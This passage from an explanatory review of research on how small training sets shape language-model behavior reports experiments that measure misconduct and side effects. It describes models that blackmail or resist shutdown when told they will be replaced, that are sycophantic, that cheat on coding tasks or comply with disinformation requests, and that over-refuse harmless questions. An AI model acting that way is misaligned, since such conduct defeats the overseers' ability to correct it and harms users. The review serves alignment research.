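In the most efficient dataset, the user rather than the AI faces a dilemma and asks the AI for advice. Usually, breaking a norm or getting around oversight would help the user reach a reasonable goal. In one example, the security architect of a power grid wants to let automated defenses cut off more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to pick a limit, asks what caused an earlier outage and suggests ways to speed up the approvals.

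Kutasov and colleagues made this "difficult advice" set in six steps:

1. They divided Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave, into sections.
2. For each section, they generated scenarios in which a user needs help with a hard problem.
3. Claude drafted the user's prompt.
4. Claude reviewed the prompt and rewrote it.
5. Claude answered it, with temporary instructions to follow the constitution.
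6. Claude reread the whole exchange alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

Training on three million tokens of this advice reduced misconduct about as much as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests. In a published example from the blackmail test, a model trained on the advice set considered five options, rejected blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethical principles, and accepted its shutdown.

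Leaving out step 4 raised the misconduct rate from about 1% to 2%, which is within the margin of error. Leaving out step 6, which revises the answers, raised it to 19%, hardly better than before training. The unrevised answers came from a model instructed to follow the constitution, so most of them were probably decent advice. But the revision could change anything about an answer, including its reasons, tone and thoroughness. The result shows that the quality of the answers matters a great deal, but it doesn't show which changes lowered the misconduct rate.

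A team at Google DeepMind used a similar recipe on Gemini 3 Flash. The training data consisted of single exchanges, mostly about difficult advice, but the model also behaved better in long conversations and when using tools. The team thought critiquing and rewriting was the most important stage, though it didn't test this by leaving the stage out.

Three million tokens is small only compared with a full training mix. It is 0.003% of the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3 Think's mid-training, but about a hundred times the size of the dataset that Solaiman and Dennison used on GPT-3. Kutasov and colleagues don't say how many conversations the three million tokens contain. If all the conversations are about as long as the one published in full, there are roughly 2,500, ten times as many as in either of the small sets behind Tülu 3's mistakes. Kutasov and colleagues also seem to have trained Claude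 on the advice separately, so a million other examples didn't dilute its effect.

### The danger of training on the test

With enough data, training on scenarios like those in the tests lowered the misconduct rate to about 1%. But it didn't reduce misbehavior on a broader automated assessment, where the model trained on advice did best.

Anthropic had already used such scenarios to train a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from its training data it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in many other ways, so the experimental models are better evidence.

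A test covers only a few of the situations a developer cares about. If training covers only those few, the score improves but the other situations remain uncovered, and the developer can no longer use the test to detect that gap. Kutasov and colleagues think training directly on a test is sensible for narrow faults, such as one known trick for getting around a model's safeguards, but they considered blackmail a symptom of a broader problem.

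### The same examples can teach different values

The effect of a demonstration set also depends on what the model learned before. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They wrote two model specs, documents that describe how a model should behave and why. Both specs included the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American things. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, each on synthetic documents about a different spec, and then trained both on identical conversations about cheese.

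The copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, fashion and transportation, while the other copy favored pro-American positions on politics and culture. The documents had less effect on models that weren't trained on the cheese conversations.

The method also worked on misconduct. Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation and tested models as email agents that discover they may be replaced:

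| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Models first trained on 41 million tokens of documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations to reach a given misconduct rate, though they didn't necessarily need less training data in total. However, with tens of thousands of demonstrations that included written-out reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents.

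So the same small set can teach different models different things. The documents influenced which of several possible lessons the model learned from the cheese conversations. A developer who reuses a demonstration set on a new model can't count on the same effect, and a change in mid-training could alter what an unchanged fine-tuning set teaches.

### How well does earlier training hold?

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models and got mixed results. For a trait T, such as preferring cheaper things, they calculated

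T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither).

A positive value means that the documents and the conversations had a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Of the 12 values (two specs for each model), six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. The American spec had its strongest effect on Llama, but the affordability spec had no effect on that model. Each value comes from a single training run, so some of the inconsistency may be noise.

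In a second experiment, Baines and colleagues invented a shipping business in which an AI clerk assigns crews to voyages, either by following a charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained the 110-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which both rules pick the same crew. When the two rules picked different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

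The team then replaced 164 of those assignments (2%) with cases in which the clerk breaks the charter to save money, and the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. The reverse experiment had a smaller effect. A model trained on documents about saving money chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, and 164 charter examples reduced this to 46%.

Local share helps explain why so few examples had such a large effect. The other 8,028 assignments fit both rules, so the 164 were the only fine-tuning examples that distinguished between them. In ordinary conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

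The documents offered some protection in the misconduct experiment. When 2% of the fine-tuning answers contradicted the spec, Qwen2.5-32B trained on the documents misbehaved 31% of the time, compared with 65% for a copy that hadn't trained on them. But with no contradictory answers, the rate was only 6%.

The documents were also not a reliable substitute for demonstrations. After training on documents about a fictional version of the Python programming language, GLM-4.5-Air followed four of the language's rules 75% of the time. Baines and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 1,024 examples, most of which demonstrated four other rules, and its use of the original four fell to 50%. The demonstrations seem to have made the model less likely to follow the rules they didn't cover.

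OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a more discouraging result from training a model on 340 million tokens of documents about AIs that behave well. After training in reasoning, the model did no better on realistic agent tests than one trained on documents about AIs behaving badly. But the experiment used no demonstrations of good behavior, so it doesn't show what the documents would have done in combination with them.

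### Choosing examples of refusal

Fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless data can weaken its refusals of harmful requests, and adding a few safety examples to the data can limit this effect. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested which examples work best. They fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus a small number of safety examples, then scored its answers to harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful).

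They first compared four kinds of example, 50 at a time. Refusals of harmful requests worked better than safe answers to harmful requests, needless refusals or ordinary helpful answers. They then chose such refusals evenly from different categories of harm and compared them with a random selection of safety examples:

| Safety examples added | Harm score, random selection | Harm score, refusals from every category |
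|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Careful selection helped most at around 150 examples and made little difference at 1,000. Adding examples helped more than choosing them carefully, since 250 random examples did better than 150 chosen ones.

Pham and colleagues claim in their abstract that 0.05% more data reduced harm by 41%. The reduction actually took 100 examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000, and comes from one run of a different selection method. With 150 examples, that method did slightly worse.

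More safety examples also led to more needless refusals. The test for these uses harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). A developer who adds safety examples until the harm score stops falling may therefore end up with a model that refuses harmless questions.

### Showing the model where to stop

True invention claims solved this problem for Tülu 3, and the same remedy works for refusals. *STAR-1* (2025) trained reasoning models on 1,000 safety examples and found that they had begun to refuse harmless questions. For each harmful request, the researchers had GPT-4o write a harmless one with a similar structure. They added the 915 that passed a filter, with answers, to the training data. Two models then answered an average of 78.1% of harmless but sensitive questions, up from 68.9%.

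*Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political persuasion but answer other questions about politics. Adding pairs of requests from near the boundary between the two reduced needless refusals but also lowered the rate of correct refusals from 92% to 88%. That may be a good tradeoff for a general assistant, but perhaps not where a single missed refusal could do serious harm.

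Like refusals, requests for clarification can become too frequent after training. Google DeepMind's team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so it wrote examples of Gemini doing this. Each example was reasonable by itself, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?" The team attributes this to training on too many such examples, which teaches a model to do the same thing everywhere. It also found that mixing in ordinary fine-tuning data, which covers many requests unrelated to the trait being trained, helped prevent strange behavior.

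### Rewarding good behavior

A small part of the data used in reinforcement learning can also steer a model. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) generated realistic conversations that test 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 domains. In one conversation, a warehouse director wants the lights on 620 robots to look brighter for an important visitor in 50 minutes. In a good answer, the model avoids updating the whole fleet and looks for a change that is easy to reverse.

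The team trained two OpenAI models with the same amount of computing. For one of them, these conversations replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement-learning data, and the reward depended on how well each answer met criteria written for the trait. This model scored better than the other on 44 of 53 evaluations that weren't part of the project, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It improved significantly on 30 evaluations and declined significantly on three, in the statistical sense.

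The effect carried over between subjects. A model whose special conversations were all about health improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Another model improved on health evaluations even though the team had removed every conversation about health and science. Political views spread from economics answers in a similar way, but in this case the developers intended the effect.

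The team then kept the same conversations but rewarded answers for general helpfulness. The resulting model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model trained with the original reward had improved significantly on seven. Exposure to difficult situations therefore did little by itself. The improvement depended on which answers the training favored, much as the advice set worked only with rewritten answers.

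Needless refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But refusals can't account for most of the gains. On questions that both models answered, the specially trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

Fine-tuning on bad medical advice also harmed it less. Its score on general misalignment questions fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the other model in this test. But the other model had gone through no reinforcement learning, so any long reinforcement-learning run might offer the same protection.

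These results are encouraging for steering in a realistic mix, since the other 95% of the reinforcement-learning data was ordinary. But 5% is about 200 times the share of identity prompts in Tülu 3's whole training mix, and the study doesn't show whether a few hundred conversations would be enough.

### Which ingredients matter?

Giving reasons, covering varied situations and showing where a behavior should stop all seem to make a small set more effective, but the evidence is better for some of these than for others.

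The cleanest test of whether giving reasons helps used documents instead of demonstrations. Li and colleagues took a spec with five rules and lengthened it in two ways, by explaining the values behind the rules or by adding more detailed rules. Both versions reduced misconduct, but the explanations did more to stop models from twisting a rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B twisted rules this way 20% of the time with the basic rules, 12% with the detailed ones and 2% with the explanations. For demonstrations, the evidence comes from generating or rewriting whole answers, which can change more than the reasons. A stricter test would delete only the reasons from the advice set.

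The benefit of variety seems to depend on the size of the set. When Pham and colleagues spread 150 safety examples evenly over the categories of harm, without selecting for refusals, the harm score was 1.32, compared with 1.48 for 150 random examples. With 500 examples, the score was 0.64 for both methods, presumably because a random sample of that size already covers most categories. Variety in format can matter too. For example, including tool definitions that went unused helped Claude's safety training carry over to agent tasks.

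Examples that show a model where to stop have the most direct support. When researchers added them to otherwise similar training data, overreactions fell, both for refusals and for Tülu 3's invention denials. Developers may need many such examples, though. *STAR-1* used almost as many harmless requests as harmful ones, and its models still refused more than a fifth of the harmless test questions. Writing another 200 examples to accompany a set of 200 takes little work, but the developer has to guess which harmless requests the model will confuse with the ones in the set.

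## Can an auditor foresee the effect by reading the data?

One person could read Tülu 3's 250 invention denials in an afternoon, which would be impossible with a training mix of a million examples. Small sets would be the easiest part of a mix to check if careful reading were enough to foresee side effects. A reader might well have foreseen the trouble with the invention denials, since the answers keep denying claims and a reader would naturally wonder what happens when a claim is true. The effect of the 200 economics answers, which moved GPT-4.1's views on medicine and criminal justice, would have been much harder to foresee, because each was a dry, defensible answer to an academic question.

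### Ordinary-looking sets with unexpected effects

Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects, too few to measure how well anyone can predict those effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organization Transluce, released 6,575 more. Each dataset has about 150 prompts with answers, and training on it makes a model more likely to show one of eight behaviors, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user or answering as if it were the 19th century.

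The team measured whether each set had its effect, whether it looked natural and whether the effect was surprising. To test for the effect, they fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on the set and gave it 75 to 96 prompts chosen to bring out the behavior. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how clearly it showed the behavior. They counted a set as having its effect if the fine-tuned model's average score was above the 95% confidence interval for the original model and at least three answers showed some sign of the behavior.

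An OpenAI model judged naturalness by comparing pairs of sets and picking the one that looked more like real post-training data. It rated many of the sets as natural as a sample of Tülu 3's demonstrations. Three versions of GPT-5.6 tested how surprising the effects were by reading each set in full and picking its effect from the list of eight behaviors. All three were wrong about 20% of the sets. Claude Opus 4.8 guessed up to four times per set without a list. It fully identified the behavior in 19% of the sets, and none of its guesses matched at all in another 19%.

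One set of everyday questions and answers had nothing to do with distress, yet the model trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies.

Many of the effects are weak, and for some behaviors fine-tuning on ordinary data is enough to pass the team's test. For a later release, Ye and colleagues added a control much like the random removals described earlier. They trained 40 models on random samples of 150 Tülu 3 demonstrations and required a set to beat those models' average by three standard deviations. When they retrained the model on 540 of the sets that had passed, only 66% passed again. The effects do extend beyond one small model, though. Of the original sets, 72% also raised the behavior in all five other models the team tried, which had 1 to 14 billion parameters, but that test didn't include the new control.

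### Researchers against a frontier model

Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to predict the effects of 64 of the sets. After excluding four people who failed an attention check, they had 168 guesses from 21 researchers, most of them PhD students. Many sets cause several of the eight behaviors, so a guess counted as correct if it named any of them. A random guess would be right 50% of the time. The researchers were right 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was right 86% of the time.

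These scores are less impressive than they look because two thirds of the sets made the trained model resist shutdown. Someone who gave that answer every time would have scored at least 67%, better than the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol also benefited from this. It failed to name the intended behavior in 82 trials, but it answered "resisting shutdown" in 64 of them, and 44 of those answers counted as correct. If only the intended behavior counts, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57%, still well above the researchers' 21% and the 12.5% expected by chance.

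We can't use this collection to estimate how often the side effects of ordinary training data are predictable, because the team searched for sets whose effects would surprise a reader. The 64 sets in this study still varied in difficulty, with equal numbers from each of four levels based on how many of the three AI auditors had found the intended behavior. The researchers scored 24 points above chance on the easiest level and 5 points above on the hardest. They also did worse on the sets that looked most natural.

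The experiment was also a weak test of careful reading. The researchers initially saw ten examples from each set, opened the rest in only 35% of trials, and spent a median of 2.6 minutes per set. The AI auditors received all 150 examples, which may explain part of their lead. A person who spent an afternoon on one set might do much better. But the researchers knew that every set had an effect and could choose it from a list of eight, advantages that a developer reading a new dataset doesn't have.

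### Forecasting failures before training

A developer usually wants to know whether a dataset will cause a problem at all. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a prediction task. The forecaster gets a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a type of failure, such as deception or sycophancy, and estimates the probability that training the model on the dataset would make that failure meaningfully more common.

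Their benchmark has over 5,000 such questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure. Ten datasets have a deliberate flaw in one field, such as sycophantic business advice, and six contain accurate answers to factual questions. The other 16 come from real post-training data, and the team replaced 10% to 50% of the examples in ten of these with flawed ones.

To find out which failures emerged, the team trained the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each type of failure, each with one misaligned option, and asked every question 20 times. They counted a failure as having emerged if the model chose the misaligned option reliably more often than before training and the increase was larger than harmless fine-tuning typically causes in that model. They tested forecasters on 426 cases that combined the five most capable models with datasets held back from the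 forecaster's training. The failure had emerged in 95 of these cases.

The team's own forecaster combines four signals:

- **F**, how often this type of failure emerged in earlier training runs with other models and datasets.
- **C**, how coherently the dataset pushes toward this failure. An AI auditor samples 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples and writes a report, and a second AI model scores the dataset from the report and some of the examples.
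- **B**, the highest such score across all the types of failure, which indicates how broadly the data might corrupt the model.
- **M**, how often the model chose the misaligned option before training.

A logistic regression turns them into log-odds:

log-odds = −1.97 + 0.96F − 0.50C + 2.40B − 0.19M.

Each signal is measured in standard deviations from its average. If all four are average, the log-odds are −1.97, a probability of 12%. If C and B are both one standard deviation higher, the probability rises to 48%. C and B are almost the same measurement, with a correlation of 0.97, and the forecaster works just as well without C, so the negative weight on C doesn't mean that a coherent push toward a failure is reassuring.

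Chen and colleagues scored forecasters mainly by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a forecaster rates failure as more likely in a randomly chosen case where it emerged than in a randomly chosen case where it didn't, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the forecaster ranked every failure above every non-failure. The team's forecaster scored 0.80, so it correctly ordered about 25,000 of the 31,445 such pairs among the 426 cases. Of the frontier models the team asked directly, the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.65, and the worst scored 0.48.

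Much of that 0.80 doesn't depend on reading the data. F alone scores 0.71, because some failures emerge much more often than others whatever the dataset. But F is the same for every dataset, so it can't help a developer choose between datasets. When each type of failure is scored separately, F scores exactly 0.50 and the full forecaster about 0.79.

A forecaster with an AUROC of 0.80 still makes many mistakes. On a version of the test with equal numbers of failures and non-failures, it was right 70% of the time. If it were equally accurate on both kinds of case, and 22% of datasets caused the failure, about three in five of its warnings would be false alarms. That may be acceptable if a warning only leads to a closer look, but such warnings are a poor basis for discarding data.

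### Can forecasts clean the data?

Chen and colleagues also tried to find the individual examples responsible. In one test, 250 of 1,000 examples were coding answers in which the assistant deliberately gave poor help. An AI classifier found 2% of the 250 by itself and 21% when it could also see the forecaster's signals, which would still leave about 200 of them in the data.

They then applied the method to 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a real post-training dataset, and removed 244. On the multiple-choice questions, four models trained on the remaining conversations were slightly less misaligned than models trained on all 1,000. Removing 244 random conversations worked less well for two of the models but better for GPT-4.1. In GPT-4.1, misaligned answers rose by 1.3 percentage points after training on the full data, 1.2 after guided removal and 0.7 after random removal.

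The benefit was also unclear in open conversation. GPT-5.5 held 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns with each version of GPT-4.1 and rated how concerning its behavior was on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 2.82 for the original model, 2.95 after training on all the data and 2.91 after the guided removal. The last two are statistically indistinguishable. UltraChat may have contained too little harmful material for its removal to matter. Even so, the method lowers the score on the multiple-choice questions it learned from but isn't yet a reliable way to make a model behave better.

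### Why the two results don't conflict

Frontier models easily beat researchers in Transluce's study, but barely beat chance when Chen and colleagues asked them for forecasts. In Transluce's study, every set had an effect, and the model only had to pick a behavior from a list. In the forecasting benchmark, the failure being forecast didn't emerge in most cases, so the forecaster had to judge whether the data would affect a particular model strongly enough to cause it. A reader can see that some advice is a bit flattering without knowing whether training on a thousand such answers would make GPT-4.1 sycophantic.

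In an early experiment, Ye and colleagues let the AI auditors answer "none of the above", but they removed the option because the auditors chose it too often. So the 86% depends partly on telling the auditors that there is something to find.

The forecasting results also suggest that frontier models mainly lack knowledge of how training changes a model. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the four signals, its AUROC rose to 0.785, close to that of their own forecaster, though its probabilities were less accurate. Three frontier models improved from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76 when shown what had happened to weaker models trained on the same data. Two of the four signals came from AI models reading the dataset, so their reading is useful, but it has to be combined with a record of past training runs.

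### Simulating training with activations

All these auditors read the data as text. Another approach is to look at the model's internal states, or activations, as it processes the data. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used these activations in *From Data to Behavior* to imitate the effect of training without changing the model's parameters.

They first run the untrained model on n training examples and record its internal state at the last token of each one. The average is

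h = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n.

Then they ask the model a test question and, while it computes the answer, replace its internal state a with

a′ = a + kh,

where k sets the strength of the effect. They do this in every layer. If the model starts to favor pandas, they predict that training on the data would make it favor pandas too.

The team tested this on datasets that make a model fond of something the text never obviously mentions. People and language models had screened the examples to remove any apparent connection. A keyword search and GPT-4o both failed to find the bias. The table gives the percentage of answers in which Qwen3-14B named each item as its favorite:

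| Favorite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the right direction in three of the four cases, even though the text reveals so little. It was much less reliable about the size of the effect. It predicted that the model would name Reagan about a fifth of the time, but the model named him almost every time. For New York, it predicted a small rise, but the rate fell sharply. The rate also fell sharply after training on ordinary data, so something other than the hidden bias was probably responsible.

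The predictions in the table may also be better than an auditor could manage. Wang and colleagues tried values of k from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. An auditor who didn't know the outcome would have to choose k some other way, and the choice affects the prediction. In a test with only four Reagan examples, the predicted rate was 16% with k at 1 and 18% with k at 2, but 0% with k at 3, because values that high made the model produce nonsense.

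The method was no better at comparing risks. It predicted that two sets of harmless instructions would make Qwen3-14B less safe than two sets of code would. In fact, training on either set of code made the model less safe than training on either set of instructions.

Wang and colleagues emphasize that their method takes less computing than fine-tuning. A prediction for Qwen3-14B took about 450 seconds on one processor, compared with 1,708 to 2,519 seconds for fine-tuning. This matters less for a set of 250 examples, since a developer could train a copy of the model on them with little computing. Deciding what to ask the copy is harder, and the prediction method also needs a list of test questions. Training the copy on the set alone could also mislead the developer, since the rest of the training data may weaken the effect, and data that is harmless alone can be harmful in a mixture.

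Applying the method to the whole mix instead would raise another problem, because h would be averaged over all of Tülu 3's demonstrations and the 250 invention examples would contribute almost nothing to it. In these experiments, every example in a biased dataset came from the biased source, and the team acknowledges that a mixture would be harder.

### Finding concepts in preference pairs

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe a method that doesn't require an auditor to guess the behavior in advance. The paper comes from Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's activations down into many features. Each feature tends to respond to something recognizable, such as a refusal or a table.

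The researchers group related features into concepts and sort the preference pairs into clusters, for example by the kind of prompt. For each pair, they calculate a score u, which is positive if a concept is more active in the preferred answer and negative if it is more active in the rejected one. They then compare

Δ = (average u inside the cluster) − (average u outside it).

Suppose that u for refusals averages −0.15 on requests for violent fiction and 0.01 elsewhere. Then Δ is −0.16, and the auditor predicts that training will make the model refuse such requests less often. The auditor has to subtract the average elsewhere because preferred answers are often longer, which makes many concepts more active in them on any subject.

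The team tested the predictions on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using Dolci, the open data used to train Olmo 3. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the actual changes that the predictions explained. R² was 0.9 when they looked for concepts rewarded across the dataset, but 0.58 for behaviors tied to particular kinds of prompt. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, which promotes a product based on this research, gives only the higher figure.

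The lower figure is more relevant to small sets. Bhalla and colleagues say that the clusters of prompts are often only about 0.1% of the data. Dolci has around 260,000 preference pairs, so such a cluster would contain about 260, roughly as many examples as Tülu 3's invention set. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the predictions are worse here because a cluster this small may not noticeably change the model. They also measured the actual changes with the same features, on prompts from the same dataset, so neither figure measures how well the method would predict behavior on unfamiliar requests.

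The method's findings are more persuasive than the correlations. It showed that Dolci often rewards answers to unsafe requests, especially when the user presents them as fiction, and standard safety tests confirmed that the trained model refused fewer harmful requests. Another cluster rewarded praise for users with nonsensical theories of physics. General tests of sycophancy had shown almost no change, so a developer relying on them would have missed this problem.

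The oddest cluster Goodfire describes contains requests for stories in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and the smell kills the fish. The preferred answers are vivid, detailed stories, and the rejected ones are polite refusals. After training, the model wrote such stories enthusiastically. An auditor would be unlikely to write a test for this in advance.

After finding these clusters, the team had limited success in undoing their effects. They tried to reduce four behaviors tied to particular prompts: the praise for bad physics, the questionable fan fiction, made-up links on sensitive subjects, and recognizing which benchmark a question came from. All four became less common on average, but only the reduction in made-up links was statistically reliable.

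The fan fiction shows why removing a small set of examples may not be enough. Bhalla and colleagues removed the matching examples from the preference data, but training still made the model somewhat more willing to write the stories. They found a much larger cluster of similar examples in Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning data. An auditor who read only the preference pairs would have missed most of the examples.

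### Who can read the data?

Goodfire could find the fish stories, and Murray and colleagues could trace Tülu 3's invention denials, because the developers of both models had published their training data. When the data is public, an outsider can read a suspicious set of examples, count the other examples that relate to its subject, and retrain the model without the set.

For most commercial models, only the developer can inspect the training data. Ye and colleagues cite the business training in Claude Opus 4.7 as a real case where ordinary-looking data had an unexpected side effect, in this case dishonesty. But Anthropic hasn't published that data, so no one outside the company can test whether a careful reader, or GPT-5.6 Sol, would have predicted the effect.

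An auditor with access to the model still needs its training data. Chen and colleagues could include GPT-4.1 in their benchmark because OpenAI lets customers fine-tune it, but their forecasts concern the data they supplied, not the data OpenAI used. Outsiders can study the activations of open-weight models such as Qwen3, but if the developer keeps the post-training mix private, they can't run that data through the model.

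Legal disclosure rules are unlikely to help much with small sets. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. According to the Act's recitals, this summary should be broad in scope instead of technically detailed, for example by listing the main data collections. Such a summary would probably not single out a few hundred demonstrations written by a developer's staff. Even if it did, it wouldn't include the examples themselves, which all of these methods need.

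Confidential access for outside auditors would be more useful, and Chen and colleagues suggest that forecasts could support such audits. Auditors who received only the data could read it and make forecasts from the text, but they would also need the model's weights to use either of the methods based on activations.

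## Can the responsible examples be found after training?

After training, an auditor can observe the model's behavior and search the data for its cause, rather than guess in advance what a dataset will do. TURF does this from text alone, while other methods use the model's internals to score how much each training example contributed to a behavior. The best check on any of these methods is again to retrain without the highest-scoring examples and compare the result with that of removing examples at random.

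### Four ways to score an example

The simplest method is to have a language model read and rate each example. Rosser and Lee (2026) used this method to search Olmo 3's fine-tuning data for the sources of seven behaviors. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash score examples from −5 to 5 against a description of each behavior, and told it to ignore the topic and look for indirect signs, such as answers that avoid disagreement.

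A probe is a small classifier that works on a model's activations. To build one for a habit such as telling users that their feelings are valid, Rosser and Lee had a larger Olmo model write some answers with the habit and some without. They recorded the activations for both kinds and fitted a logistic regression to separate them. This gives a direction w, and a training example x gets the score

s(x) = w · (h(x) − μ),

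where h(x) is the average activation over the example and μ is the average over the training set.

Another method compares the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. On prompts that bring out the behavior, the activations shift by some average amount v. An example gets a high score if the activations on it shifted in the same direction:

s(x) = v · (h_after(x) − h_before(x)).

Influence functions use gradients instead. The estimated effect of giving example m slightly more weight is

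influence = −∇φ · H⁻¹ ∇ℓₘ,

where φ measures the behavior, ℓₘ is the loss on the example, and H contains the second derivatives of the loss on the whole training set. Without H⁻¹, this would be the inner product that measured how training on one answer changes another. H⁻¹ gives more weight to parameter changes that the rest of the data hardly resists. For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC.

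### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

Knowing which stage of training produced a behavior narrows the search for the responsible examples. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, rather than later stages such as reinforcement learning. In OLMo 2, however, Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) shows that one problem clearly began with preference training, which could be determined because the developers had released copies of the model from before and after that stage.

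Researchers asked an earlier and a later copy of the 7-billion-parameter model for a message spreading false information about a competitor. Both refused. When the researchers added "(no more than 50 words)" to the request, the earlier copy still refused every time, but the later one complied 95% of the time.

Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 requests that showed this pattern. For each request, they ran the later copy's harmful answer and the earlier copy's refusal through the earlier copy, then subtracted the refusal's activations from the harmful answer's. They call the average difference a probe, though it isn't a classifier. Adding it to the earlier copy's activations made that copy comply with harmful requests, but only those with a formatting instruction, so the probe seems to capture this particular behavior.

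They then calculated the difference between the preferred and rejected answers in each of the 378,000 preference pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the probe. In one of the top pairs, the user requests a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and the poem is preferred over a refusal. In the pairs at the bottom of the ranking, the refusal is preferred. GPT-4o had chosen the preferred answers by grading answers against a rubric, and it evidently didn't treat refusals consistently.

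Retraining confirmed that the data was responsible:

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with an answer from any of four models | 84% |

Twenty models had written the answers, and a variant of the probe picked out the four to remove. Swapping answers slightly reduced the model's math score.

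This is the best evidence that attribution can work on a problem nobody planted, but 30,000 pairs are 8% of the data, which is not a small set. Removing that many pairs worked better when the probe ranked them than when an AI judge or a gradient-based method did. Both of those rankings did better than the probe's when Xiao and Aranguri removed only 3,000 pairs, the smallest number they tried.

The probe's cost advantage is also smaller than it looks. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with the gradient-based method and $500 with the judge, but these figures exclude the cost of building the probe, for which Xiao and Aranguri generated and scored about 3.2 million answers.

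### Most behaviors in Olmo 3 survived removal

Rosser and Lee expected similar success with Olmo 3. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter mid-trained model on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of its demonstrations, and selected seven behaviors on which the model had changed:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning liberal
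- favoring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests.

For each behavior and scoring method, they removed the top-scoring 10% of examples, retrained the model, and compared the result with random removal, then repeated the test with the top 25%. Only refusal clearly fell more than with random removal. The probe also seemed to work for ethical frameworks, but the model retrained for that test had barely learned to act as an assistant.

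Removing the 2,500 top-ranked examples didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often. This is especially surprising because only about 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, contain "valid" along with a word such as "feelings" or "concern".

Training on coding problems alone brought out most of the behaviors, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides, but it didn't increase refusals. When Rosser and Lee added the examples that the judge or probe had linked to refusal, the model began refusing again, so training on those examples does cause refusals.

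Perhaps the scoring methods were just bad at finding the right examples. To check, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, which produced emergent misalignment. They then removed 6,000 examples in different ways and retrained:

| How they chose the examples to remove | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
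| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation changes | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| AI judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

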